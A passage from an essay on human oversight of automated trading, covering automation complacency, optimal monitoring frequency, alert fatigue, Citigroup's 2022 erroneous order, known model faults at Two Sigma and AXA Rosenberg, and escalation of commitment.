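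In finance, such systems are being proposed before there is good evidence on how well people supervise them. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system in which 44 AI agents forecast returns, build portfolios by 21 competing methods, and criticise and vote on one another's work. A human writes the investment policy and oversees the process, which Ang and colleagues consider a higher role than doing the analysis. But Bainbridge warned about this arrangement, because a supervisor who no longer makes forecasts will gradually get worse at judging them. One agent also rewrites the others' code and instructions based on past results, so the supervisor's knowledge of the system goes out of date. The agents may catch some of one another's errors, but they could miss the same ones if they run on the same language model. The paper illustrates the design with a single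 run in March 2026 and does not test the human supervisor.

### How often a reliable system needs checking

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone watching several systems has to divide their attention. If one system almost never fails, the best plan is to check it rarely, and someone who follows that plan will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it does fail. They add that calling this complacency blames the operator for what may be poor system design, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

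Proving complacency therefore requires calculating the best rate of checking and showing that people checked less often than that. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation by assigning penalties to the ways people divide their attention. By this measure, participants with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties for how they monitored it than the others did. This result supports the original interpretation, but it depends on the penalties the model assigns.

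In that simulation the best strategy was the same at every level of reliability. In trading it usually isn't, because a fault can keep losing money until somebody finds it. Suppose a model holds a $10 million position and develops a fault on one trading day in 100. A fault that ran all day would lose 1% of the position, or $100,000. Each check takes ten minutes, costs $20 and always finds the fault. If the desk makes n evenly spaced checks a day, a fault runs for 1/(2n) of a day on average before somebody finds it, so the expected daily cost is:

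20n + 0.01 × 100,000 / (2n) = 20n + 500/n

The total cost is lowest at five checks a day, when the desk spends $100 on checking and expects to lose $100 to faults. Fewer checks would add more in expected losses than they save, and more checks would cost more than the losses they prevent. The best number of checks depends on the position and the fault rate.

| Position | Days with a fault | Best number of checks a day | Expected daily cost |
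|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 100 | 5 | $200 |
| $10 million | 1 in 400 | 2.5 | $100 |
| $40 million | 1 in 100 | 10 | $400 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 50 | $2,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 400 | 25 | $1,000 |

When a position quadruples, the desk should check the model twice as often, even if the model is no less reliable. Firms tend to give more money to models with good records, so reliability and position size often rise together. Suppose the fault rate falls to a quarter of what it was while the position grows from $10 million to $1 billion. The desk should then increase its checks from five a day to 25. A supervisor who considered only the improved record would cut them to 2.5 a day, and the expected daily cost would be $5,050 instead of $1,000.

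The calculation assumes that losses grow in proportion to the position. A very large position is more expensive to correct because the firm's own trades move the price, so the number of checks needed should rise faster than in the table. Fifty ten-minute checks would also take more than eight hours, longer than the US stock market is open, so a firm with a position that large needs automatic alarms.

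The same example shows why Moray and Inagaki are right about missed faults. Five checks in a trading day of six and a half hours are 78 minutes apart. A supervisor following the best schedule for the faults the desk expected would still miss a fault that did all its damage within 15 minutes about 80% of the time, because it would fall between two checks. Complacency is a better explanation when checking has declined even though the position has grown. A firm could find out whether this has happened from its records of who opened which monitoring screen and when.

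People can also be unprepared for a fault without misjudging anything. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) models people who can process only limited information and must choose which situations to plan for. They neglect a situation if it is improbable, if the right response to it is unrelated to what they normally do, and if preparing is less useful when others are unprepared. A runaway trading model often meets all these conditions. It is rare, it may require the desk to cancel everything instead of trading well, and a trader's plan for it is of little use if the technician who has to carry it out is unprepared.

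### When people trust an algorithm too little

Other research found the opposite tendency. In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money depending on the result. One task was to predict how well business students would do. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human, and they forgave the human's errors more easily.

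In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. They called this algorithm appreciation. Participants estimated things such as a person's weight from a photograph, and could revise their answers after receiving advice. The preference was weaker when the alternative was the participants' own judgement. National security professionals with forecasting experience relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their answers less accurate.

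These results are compatible, since the people in Dietvorst's experiments turned against the model after seeing it make mistakes, while those in Logg's had mostly not seen the algorithm fail. In a trading firm, aversion is therefore most likely with forecasting models, whose errors appear in the profit figures every day. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money on about 47% of days, so even a sound one often gives an experienced trader a reason to overrule it. Appreciation and complacency are more likely with software that places orders or calculates risk, because it seldom visibly fails and most of its users have no estimate of their own to compare it with. Compliance staff who know the system only from its developers' description are in the same position.

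A supervisor is more likely to find a fault by comparing a model's orders and positions with what they should be than by checking its profits more often, because short-run profits are noisy. Neither group of researchers studied traders, so any claim about which tendency applies to which of a firm's systems is an inference from their experiments.

### Alert fatigue

Automatic alarms relieve people of constant checking, but people start to ignore them if they go off too often. Suppose one order in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and a warning appears on that order but also on 5% of the sound ones. The traders then see about 500 false warnings for every real one. Dismissing a warning unread is almost always harmless, so they learn to do it, a pattern known as alert fatigue. Reading all 500 at half a minute each would take about four hours, which is worthwhile if the mistake could cost millions,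 but each trader experiences only the interruptions.

Citigroup's London trading subsidiary had problems with its alerts before its large mistaken order of 2022. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how, in November 2020, a trader closed a pop-up warning and sent on the orders with price limits they should not have had. The trader indicated that the desk often received this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders were overriding such warnings appropriately.

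In May 2018 the monitoring desk handled alerts one after another because its software did not rank them by size or urgency. The firm bought 2 million shares for a client, but the desk did not see in time that the exchange had rejected the matching sale, and the firm lost $2.7 million. In May 2021 an algorithm sent more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 a second. The monitors received no alert because a software bug had disabled the control that should have triggered one, and the exchange spotted the problem. People who wait for alarms need regular proof that the alarms still work, because they cannot tell from silence whether nothing is wrong or the alarm has failed.

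Warnings can also reach people who do nothing with them, as happened with automated e-mails at Knight Capital before its losses in 2012.

### Citigroup's mistaken order of 2 May 2022

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the 2022 order in detail. On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader at the London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. A tool the trader could have used to build the basket was unavailable, so they entered the order directly in the desk's order system. They typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

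The trader checked the size in only one field. It showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the sign. A data feed was down, so the system had substituted a price of −1 for the value of the index. Several other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 lines at a time, so the trader had to scroll to read the rest. One warning near the bottom concerned the $100 million limit on the whole basket, but it did not give the basket's value because of the missing data. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings, which traders are allowed to dismiss, with one click. The trader overrode them without reading the list. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, stopped 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion,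 and the trader clicked "OK".

The execution system rejected another $7 billion because of missing data and closed markets. At 08:56:40 its algorithm began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day. As it traded, four automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion, but the other 42 could continue until the trader cancelled them at 09:10:30. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close, and the firm lost $48 million.

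The trader, not the monitoring staff, discovered the error. At 09:07, while the trader was checking a colleague's booking, the risk system showed a rapidly growing bet on falling European prices. The team that watched the firm's own orders was on leave and had handed over to a desk that normally watched client orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders in the first six seconds but did not escalate them. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the news for the cause. A second monitoring team had software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the desk at 09:31, after the trader had cancelled the order, and got no reply.

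Much of this was due to poor alert design. Nobody could be expected to read 711 lines in a pop-up that one click dismissed, and the FCA called the pop-up "poorly designed". The missing price that became −1 gave false reassurance, and the second team's filter hid most of the evidence from that team. The desk also had no hard block on a basket's total value, which would have cancelled the whole order, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013.

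Some of the trader's behaviour fits automation bias. They accepted one automated figure and did not look at the others on the screen, much as Skitka's students followed the aid and ignored the gauges. Overriding the warnings looks more like alert fatigue, since traders on the desk had been receiving such pop-ups for years. The second pop-up displayed the $196 billion plainly, so layout does not explain why the trader overrode it. They may have clicked out of habit, or they may have relied on later controls to catch mistakes. It would be complacency only if they were relying on those controls.

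The evidence does not establish that the monitors were complacent. They had competing work, as in the 1993 experiment, but they were also covering an unfamiliar job, and a post on the team they replaced had been vacant for a year. Neither regulator reports how often the monitors looked at the alerts or how reliable they thought the system was, so we cannot apply Moray and Inagaki's test to their behaviour.

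The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total. Within two weeks of the order, Citigroup added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion in London and lowered the block on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million. These blocks work even if the trader ignores every warning. But a basket ten times too large, $580 million instead of $58 million, would still fall below the $4 billion limit, and stopping it might again depend on a trader reading a pop-up.

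## Known faults left in place while the model makes money

At some firms, somebody found and reported a fault in a model, and the model kept trading with it for months or years. This differs from complacency, where staff miss a fault because they have stopped looking for one. More checking would not have solved the problem at these firms, because they already knew about the fault.

### Normalisation of deviance, outcome bias and near misses

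In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation comes to accept a known fault. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber rings sealed each joint, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. In 1981, hot gas damaged a ring on the shuttle programme's second flight. The engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could survive more damage than this, and counted on the second ring if the first one failed. When later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers widened the range they considered acceptable. On the eve of Challenger's last launch, engineers at the rockets' manufacturer argued against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled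 them.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a rule because no harm has yet followed. In her account, managers followed the official procedure for accepting risks, and each decision looked reasonable beside the previous one. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. The shuttle's 24 earlier flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Similarly, a trading strategy with rare but large losses can go years without one.

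Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result depended on luck. In "Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation" (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described five studies in which students read about other people's medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient recovered in some versions and died in others. The students rated the thinking behind a decision higher when the outcome was good, although they knew everything the decision-maker had known. When asked, they said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

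A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. In "How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk" (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to evaluate a manager who had skipped safety reviews before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The mission went smoothly in one version, survived a fault by luck in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the manager nearly as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and lower after the failure. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who learned that it had survived earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same estimate of the danger.

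People do sometimes learn from near misses. Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later found that people became more cautious when a description stressed how close the disaster had come. A trading firm could therefore respond more cautiously to an incident if the report records it as "would have lost $30 million an hour later" rather than "no loss".

These findings suggest why a firm might respond weakly to a warning that has already reached it.

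### Two Sigma's open database

Two Sigma's forecasting models consist of code and parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly a model responds to each input. A simple model may have a few dozen, which a programmer can write into the code, so changing them requires the same approval as any other code change. Machine learning models can have millions, which programmers normally store separately. Two Sigma kept parameters for some of its models in a database that many employees could alter freely, so any of them could change how an approved model traded without touching its code.

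According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) January 2025 order against Two Sigma, employees had identified the weakness and warned about it by March 2019, but staff could not agree on a fix. In May 2022 somebody accidentally overwrote parameters in the database. The firm had a procedure for logging such changes in a tracking system, but nobody reviewed the entries. Two Sigma did not deal with the problem until August 2023, more than four years after the first warnings.

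Starting in November 2021, one modeller made unauthorised changes to 14 live models. The SEC identified him as Jian Wu when it announced a lawsuit against him in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). It alleges that he said the models produced unique forecasts, although his changes made them largely replicate the forecasts of other models at the firm.

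Copied forecasts are dangerous because a firm that combines models will usually bet more when several forecasts match. Suppose one model forecasts that a share will rise, and the firm buys $1 million of it. The firm might then buy another $1 million when a second model makes the same forecast. That could be reasonable if the second model is independent, but if it only copies the first, the firm has doubled its position without new evidence.

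Wu's changes earned some of Two Sigma's funds more than $400 million, while others made about $165 million less than they would have otherwise. Together, the funds were at least $235 million better off, so a manager who looked only at total profit would have had no reason to investigate. The firm voluntarily repaid the $165 million and agreed to $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

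Staff found the problem in 2023, when they noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with other models than they had expected, as Jonathan Stempel of Reuters reported. If the firm had compared every live model's parameters with the approved ones after the accidental overwrite, which came six months after Wu's first changes, it would probably have discovered what he was doing 15 months sooner. Firms often repair the immediate cause of an incident and look no further, as Knight Capital did after an earlier loss involving test data.

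In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he also tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform and, after the firm discovered his tampering, altered them again to hide it. The prosecutors say he aimed to increase his pay, which reached about $23 million for 2022. Wu was a fugitive when they announced the charges, and nobody appears to have reported an arrest or a judgment in either case since, so the claims against him remain allegations.

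Wu denied responsibility in a December 2023 court filing, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). He blamed the losses on weak controls and reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. This claim serves his defence, but if it is true, unapproved changes had become normal at Two Sigma, much as Vaughan describes. The SEC's findings alone support only the weaker conclusion that Two Sigma tolerated the open database without agreeing that it was safe. The employees who raised the problem still regarded it as a fault, whereas the shuttle engineers had come to consider damaged rings acceptable.

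Wu also blamed a feud between the firm's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that they had to agree on most decisions. Overdeck ran the modellers and Siegel the engineers, and during the pandemic the two groups argued over bonuses and recruitment. Work on a database that modellers use and engineers maintain could easily stall in such a dispute. In March 2023 the firm disclosed that the founders' disagreements were hindering some research and engineering projects. The feud is therefore a plausible cause of the delay, but there is no direct evidence that it held up work on the database.

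### The coding error at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, a US fund manager, chose its clients' shares almost entirely by model. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes how, in April 2007, two programmers connected a new risk model to the optimiser, the component that recommended each portfolio. Some parts of the risk model produced decimals and others percentages. The programmers' code did not convert them all to percentages, so the optimiser gave too little weight to common factor risks, which affect many shares at once, such as exposure to one industry.

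Suppose a portfolio's industry bets have a standard deviation of 20% a year and its company-specific risks have one of 10%. If the two are independent, the total is √(20² + 10²), or about 22%. An optimiser that receives the industry figure as 0.20 and reads it as 0.2% calculates a total of about 10%. It will then invest heavily in a favoured industry as if doing so added almost no risk.

The firm tested the risk model, but nobody independently checked the programmers' code, and simulations before the launch did not reveal the error. An employee found it in June 2009 when he compared a newer risk model with the one in use. He reported it at a meeting with Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, and proposed fixing it immediately. Rosenberg decided to wait until the new risk model was ready. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), he told the employees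 to keep quiet and said the group's chief investment officer should not be told.

Clients were already complaining about poor returns and excessive exposure to certain industries, so a team in London that reported to the chief investment officer had been testing the model since early 2009. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September employees who knew about it admitted that it existed. Later that month the investment committee approved a change that fixed it for US portfolios, although some members did not know about the error. In October, when a director asked about the model's poor performance, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The firm fixed the remaining portfolios by early November. An employee told the chief executive about the error late that month, but clients did not learn of it until April 2010.

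The error affected 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The model had run with the error for 26 months before the employee found it, so the delay in fixing it probably caused only part of the loss. Rosenberg accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a ban from the industry, without admitting or denying the findings. Stempel (2011) reported in *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* that the firm's assets fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error.

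Delaying a repair can be reasonable, because changing an optimiser triggers trades in hundreds of portfolios at once and a hurried fix can introduce another error. But that depends on what the fault costs in the meantime, and Rosenberg neither made nor requested a meaningful analysis of that cost. He also ordered secrecy, which prevented colleagues who might have disagreed from objecting.

AXA Rosenberg concealed the fault in its model but repaired it within about five months, while Two Sigma's staff discussed theirs for more than four years. Discussing a fault openly therefore does not guarantee a quick repair, because someone also needs the authority to settle the disagreement. Rosenberg had that authority but used it to postpone the repair.

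The firms also made opposite choices about access. At Two Sigma many employees could change live parameters, while at AXA Rosenberg only Rosenberg and a small, informal group around him had full access to the code. Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg pays $242m over quant coding cock-up and cover-up* reports that Robert Khuzami, the SEC's enforcement director, said quantitative managers often keep their models away from compliance and risk staff to protect trade secrets. But a firm can let risk staff read and test the code while allowing very few people to change it. This would have restricted parameter changes at Two Sigma and made AXA Rosenberg's error harder to hide.

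### Why profit weakens a warning

Firms usually review a model when it breaches a limit or clients complain, and a profitable model is less likely to cause either. Poor portfolio performance helped expose AXA Rosenberg's error. If the industry bets had made money, clients would have had less to complain about, and the London team might never have tested the model.

Profit also makes the person who gave the warning look wrong. Suppose an engineer correctly warns that a fault has a 10% chance each year of causing a huge loss. There is a 66% chance of four years without such a loss, and by then colleagues who judge by outcomes may regard the engineer as an alarmist. Those four years are only weak evidence that the fault is harmless. If the firm initially thought the fault was equally likely to be harmless or as dangerous as the engineer said, they should lower the probability that it is dangerous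 from 50% to about 40%.

Repairs also look more expensive when a model is making money. Suppose a model earns $200,000 a day and a repair would take it out of service for five days, so the firm would give up $1 million it could count on. If the fault has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, its expected cost is $2 million a year, and the repair would pay for itself in six months. But a month's delay adds only about $167,000 in expected losses, and the actual loss that month will almost certainly be zero. Managers who compare the $1 million repair with the cost of one month's delay will postpone it every time.

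Sometimes the fault contributes to the profit. An error like AXA Rosenberg's makes the model take more risk than its owners intended, which raises returns when the overweighted industries do well. Correcting the error then looks like damaging a successful strategy, especially if nobody can explain where the profits come from.

Neither case proves that profit caused the delay. The SEC traced the delay at Two Sigma to disagreement over how to fix the fault, and AXA Rosenberg's clients were unhappy with their returns throughout. The argument that profit delays repairs relies instead on experiments outside trading, Vaughan's history of the shuttle and the arithmetic of rare losses.

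### Ranking faults without drifting

Engineers can reply that every large trading system has a long list of known faults, that fixing them all would leave no time for other work, and that every change might introduce new errors. An old fault on the list is not, by itself, evidence of negligence. After a loss, investigators can always find a warning that somebody ignored, but they rarely count the warnings about faults that never did any harm. Outcome bias can therefore mislead a firm's critics as well as its managers.

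This is right, but it only justifies leaving a fault alone if the firm ranks its faults sensibly. Suppose a firm has three:

| Fault | Chance of harm in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report shows wrong totals on public holidays | 100% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| A price feed sometimes freezes | 50% | $400,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
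| Many employees can change live parameters | 2% | $150 million | $3 million | $2 million |

A firm that ranked the faults by how often they had caused trouble would fix the report first and the open parameters last. Ranking them by expected loss reverses the order. If a $150 million loss would bankrupt the firm, fixing the open parameters is even more urgent than their expected loss implies.

The weak point is the 2%. If the true figure is 0.2%, the expected loss is $300,000 and the repair can reasonably wait. Four years without harm can't show which figure is right, because the chance of that is 92% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. The firm has to estimate the danger from how the fault could do harm, including how many people have access, how large the positions are and how soon anyone would notice a change. It should write down the estimate and what would change it, so that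 nobody can later treat the absence of a loss as proof of safety.

A firm that ranks its known faults by risk can still drift into accepting dangerous ones if it lowers its standard after each incident or doesn't update its risk estimates as circumstances change. The shuttle engineers kept finding worse damage and accepting it. At a trading firm, a model's faults should become a higher priority when its positions grow tenfold, or after an accident like Two Sigma's overwrite. To guard against drift, a firm can give each accepted fault an owner and a date when the acceptance expires. The owner then has to justify leaving the fault in place as if it had just been found.

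Temporary protection also needs testing. Two Sigma's tickets could not protect anyone while nobody read them. While the argument about a permanent fix continued, the firm could have run an inexpensive nightly check that compared live parameters with the approved copy and reported differences to someone outside the modelling team.

Even a good ranking system only helps if faults reach people who can act on them. AXA Rosenberg's policy required staff to report a breakdown in risk controls to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel if it had cost $25,000 or might cost $100,000. The coding error cost more than 8,000 times the first figure. But the employee who found it reported it to the chairman, who had built the original model and owned or controlled 21% of the company. For months, nobody who knew about the error bypassed him.

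## Escalation of commitment: staying with a losing course

Firms have little reason to look for faults in a profitable model. When a model loses money, they have an obvious reason to stop it, yet some keep it running or put in more money. Doing so because of what they have already invested or decided is called escalation of commitment.

Suppose a head of research has built a model that trades $200 million, and it has lost $30 million. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) list three features of such a situation in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*: someone has committed resources to a goal, has received bad news, and must now continue or withdraw. These features are also present when continuing is sensible, so to recognize escalation, an observer has to know why the firm continued.

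A firm may keep running a losing model because it spent $5 million on data for the model and does not want to waste it. This is the sunk-cost effect. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the influence of unrecoverable past investments on a decision. The effect can also occur when nothing is failing. Escalation requires a failing course, but it can have causes other than money already spent, such as the head of research wanting to have been right.

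Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, could make the firm reluctant to sell because a sale would make the $30 million loss final. A manager who inherited the positions yesterday might feel the same reluctance. Finally, the firm may continue because the evidence still supports a positive expected return from the model, as it can even after a bad year.

A firm running a losing model can ask whether a newcomer with the same information would choose to run it at this size today. If not, the firm needs another reason to continue, such as the cost of getting out.

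### Staw's experiment and its replications

The psychologist Barry Staw published the founding experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while the others learned that another officer had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or declined further while the other division did the opposite. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

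In Staw's experiment, students gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw concluded that they were trying to justify their first decision. Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online and found a different pattern. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants gave to the division funded first.

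| First decision | 1976 experiment | 2025 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, failed | 13.1 | 8.4 |
| Another officer's choice, failed | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Own choice, succeeded | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Another officer's choice, succeeded | 8.4 | 9.0 |

In the replication, people again gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves, but they gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones. Having chosen the division increased the amount they gave by $1.4 million after a failure and $2.5 million after a success. If people were mainly justifying a mistake, the increase should have been larger after a failure. The difference between the two increases could have been due to chance.

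Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found even less support. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants gave more to the better-performing division, and who had chosen it made no detectable difference. The study omitted one step of the original, in which the students who made the first choice briefly justified it in writing. If escalation comes from a need to justify oneself, this omission could have weakened it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of replications, also lists a 2022 study by Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt, which had mixed results.

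People may favour their own choice simply because they think it is the better option. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey point out in *Preference-based escalation* that people who chose a division usually prefer it, while many of those who were assigned one would have picked the other. This explanation fits the 2025 results well, because a preference should raise the amount after success as well as after failure. The designer of a trading model may likewise keep funding it because they sincerely believe, perhaps wrongly, that it is better than the alternatives, rather than to save face.

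Other research has looked for causes besides responsibility. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of more than three decades of research that compares the proposed causes and the theories behind them. According to *The psychology of project termination*, which draws on that review, researchers have paid most attention to sunk costs, self-justification and how close a project is to completion. Sunk costs and nearness to completion can be hard to separate, since a project that has used up 90% of its budget is usually also nearly finished. Garland and Conlon (1998) separated them in studies of experienced bank managers and graduate students. They found that nearness to completion strongly increased willingness to invest, but found no typical sunk-cost effect. A trading model has no completion date, so the completion effect should be weaker in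 trading than in construction or product development. It could still affect a project to rebuild a losing model that is "almost done".

*A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment* reports a stock investment experiment in which participants first experienced a regular pattern of gains and losses, an irregular one, or gains alone. When they then faced continuous losses, only those used to irregular results persisted and escalated. Nearly every trading model makes and loses money irregularly, so its owners are in a similar position to the participants who persisted. Their persistence isn't necessarily irrational, because someone who has seen many losses reverse needs longer to notice that the current ones are different.

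### Bank loans and brokerage accounts

Field studies avoid the problem of students handling imaginary money. In "Escalation at the Credit Window" (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. This is consistent with managers being slow to admit that their own loans have failed. But a new manager also has reason to report losses early, because the predecessor gets the blame and later results look better by comparison.

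The study is most relevant to trading firms whose positions have no reliable market price, because a manager has to judge what they are worth, as with a loan. A fund that holds heavily traded shares sees its losses every day, but its managers can still delay admitting that the model has stopped working.

Terrance Odean studied 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker in "Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?" (1998). On days when investors sold something, they sold 14.8% of the shares on which they had a gain and 9.8% of those on which they had a loss. Over the following year, the winners they sold returned 3.4 percentage points more than the losers they kept. If the investors kept the losers because they expected a rebound, they were wrong on average.

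Odean's investors held on to losing shares, which is a weaker form of escalation than putting more money into them, and loss aversion could explain it even if the investors had no wish to defend their decisions. They were also private individuals who chose shares by hand. A model does not use the purchase price unless somebody writes it into the rules, so a firm that trades by model should largely avoid this pattern in its individual trades. The pattern could reappear when people decide which models to close, because each model has a visible record of gain or loss.

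Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway found in 2005 that even professional traders, dealing for their own account on the Chicago Board of Trade, regularly took more risk than usual in the afternoon after losing money in the morning. They traded by hand, so the finding applies more to people who can override a model or change how much it trades than to the model itself.

### Where people can escalate a rule-based strategy

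The head of research in the example can escalate her commitment in several ways without breaking any of the model's rules. She can keep the model running after a review that would have led to the closure of someone else's. She can increase its capital from $170 million to $250 million on the grounds that a recovery is due. She can also override its sell orders but let its buy orders through.

She can also re-fit the model, which is harder to recognise as escalation because it looks like a repair. If she tries enough new parameters, some version will avoid the $30 million loss in a backtest. The firm then approves a "new" model with a good simulated record and a drawdown of zero, although the strategy is much the same. To prevent this, the firm can count the old model's losses against its replacement unless someone outside the research team agrees that the strategy has changed.

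Explaining a loss as temporary makes each of these steps easier. An explanation such as "the market is irrational" fits a loss of any size. The firm can later check a more specific one, such as "other funds are selling the same shares, and this should stop by the end of the quarter," and hold the person who gave it to that deadline.

Some trading rules are designed to add to losing positions. Suppose a model values a share at $100 and buys 1,000 shares at $95 and again at $90, $85 and $80. By the last purchase it is losing $30,000 and holds four times its original position. A trader trying to win back a loss might make the same trades, but the designers wrote this rule before there was any loss to defend, so the trades alone are not a sign of escalation. If the rule stopped buying at $80 and somebody lowered that limit to $70 after the price had fallen, that would be a sign. In the London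 Whale case in 2012, traders at JPMorgan themselves decided to keep adding to losing positions.

### When staying is reasonable

The management scholar Michael Bowen objected in 1987 that many experiments on escalation show people facing a dilemma rather than making a clear error. Staw's students knew that a division had done badly for five years, but not what another dollar spent on it would earn. A declining division might be hopeless, or it might need more research than the healthy one. When the feedback is ambiguous, the experimenter can't say how much money would be too much. Comparing people who made the first choice with people who didn't partly answers this objection, since both groups saw the same figures. The comparison shows that at least one group's average allocation was wrong, but not which, and a difference in preferences could produce the same gap.

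The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in "Do Sunk Costs Matter?" (2010) that it is often rational to take past spending into account. Past spending can show how close a project is to success, or leave too little money to start an alternative. People known for finishing what they start may also find partners more easily. The argument about progress applies well to a half-built trading system but poorly to trading losses, because losing another million doesn't normally bring a model closer to making a profit.

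An exception is a strategy that bets on prices returning to a fair value. Suppose the model values a share at $100, but the share is worth only $70 if the model is wrong. At a price of $90, buying is worthwhile only if the probability p that the model is right exceeds two-thirds, since the share's expected value is 70 + 30p dollars. If the price falls to $80, the required probability drops to one-third. The fall is some evidence against the model, but it also raises the profit from holding the share if the model is right. A firm whose confidence in the model has dropped from 80% to 50% therefore has good reason to hold on, provided it can afford the share falling to $70.

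Stopping also has costs. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, suggest that the costs people expect to incur only if they stop may be crucial to their decision. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of bonds that mature in a year, and it expects them to earn $1 million less than cash. If selling them now would cost $3 million, holding them is cheaper, even though a fund that did not already own them would do better to keep its cash.

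These arguments make it hard for outsiders to recognize escalation. They do not by themselves justify keeping a model running, because a manager who has become attached to it can use every one of them. The firm has to estimate the chance that the model is right and the cost of stopping it, preferably with help from someone who did not build it.

### AQR's losses and recovery

AQR is a good test of escalation of commitment because its managers publicly explained why they were staying with their approach. Many of its strategies relied partly on value investing, which means buying shares that look cheap relative to measures such as profits or the accounting value of a company's assets, and betting against those that look expensive. Value investing did badly between 2018 and 2020, and investment losses and client withdrawals reduced AQR's assets under management by more than a third.

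Some features of the AQR case suggest escalation. Co-founder Cliff Asness had argued for value investing for decades, so he bore much of the personal responsibility for the strategy. In November 2019, after nearly two years of losses, he argued for modestly increasing exposure to value. The strategy kept losing for most of 2020. AQR, which started in 1998, had also suffered badly during the technology boom and recovered when the boom ended, so its managers had learned from experience that such losses can reverse.

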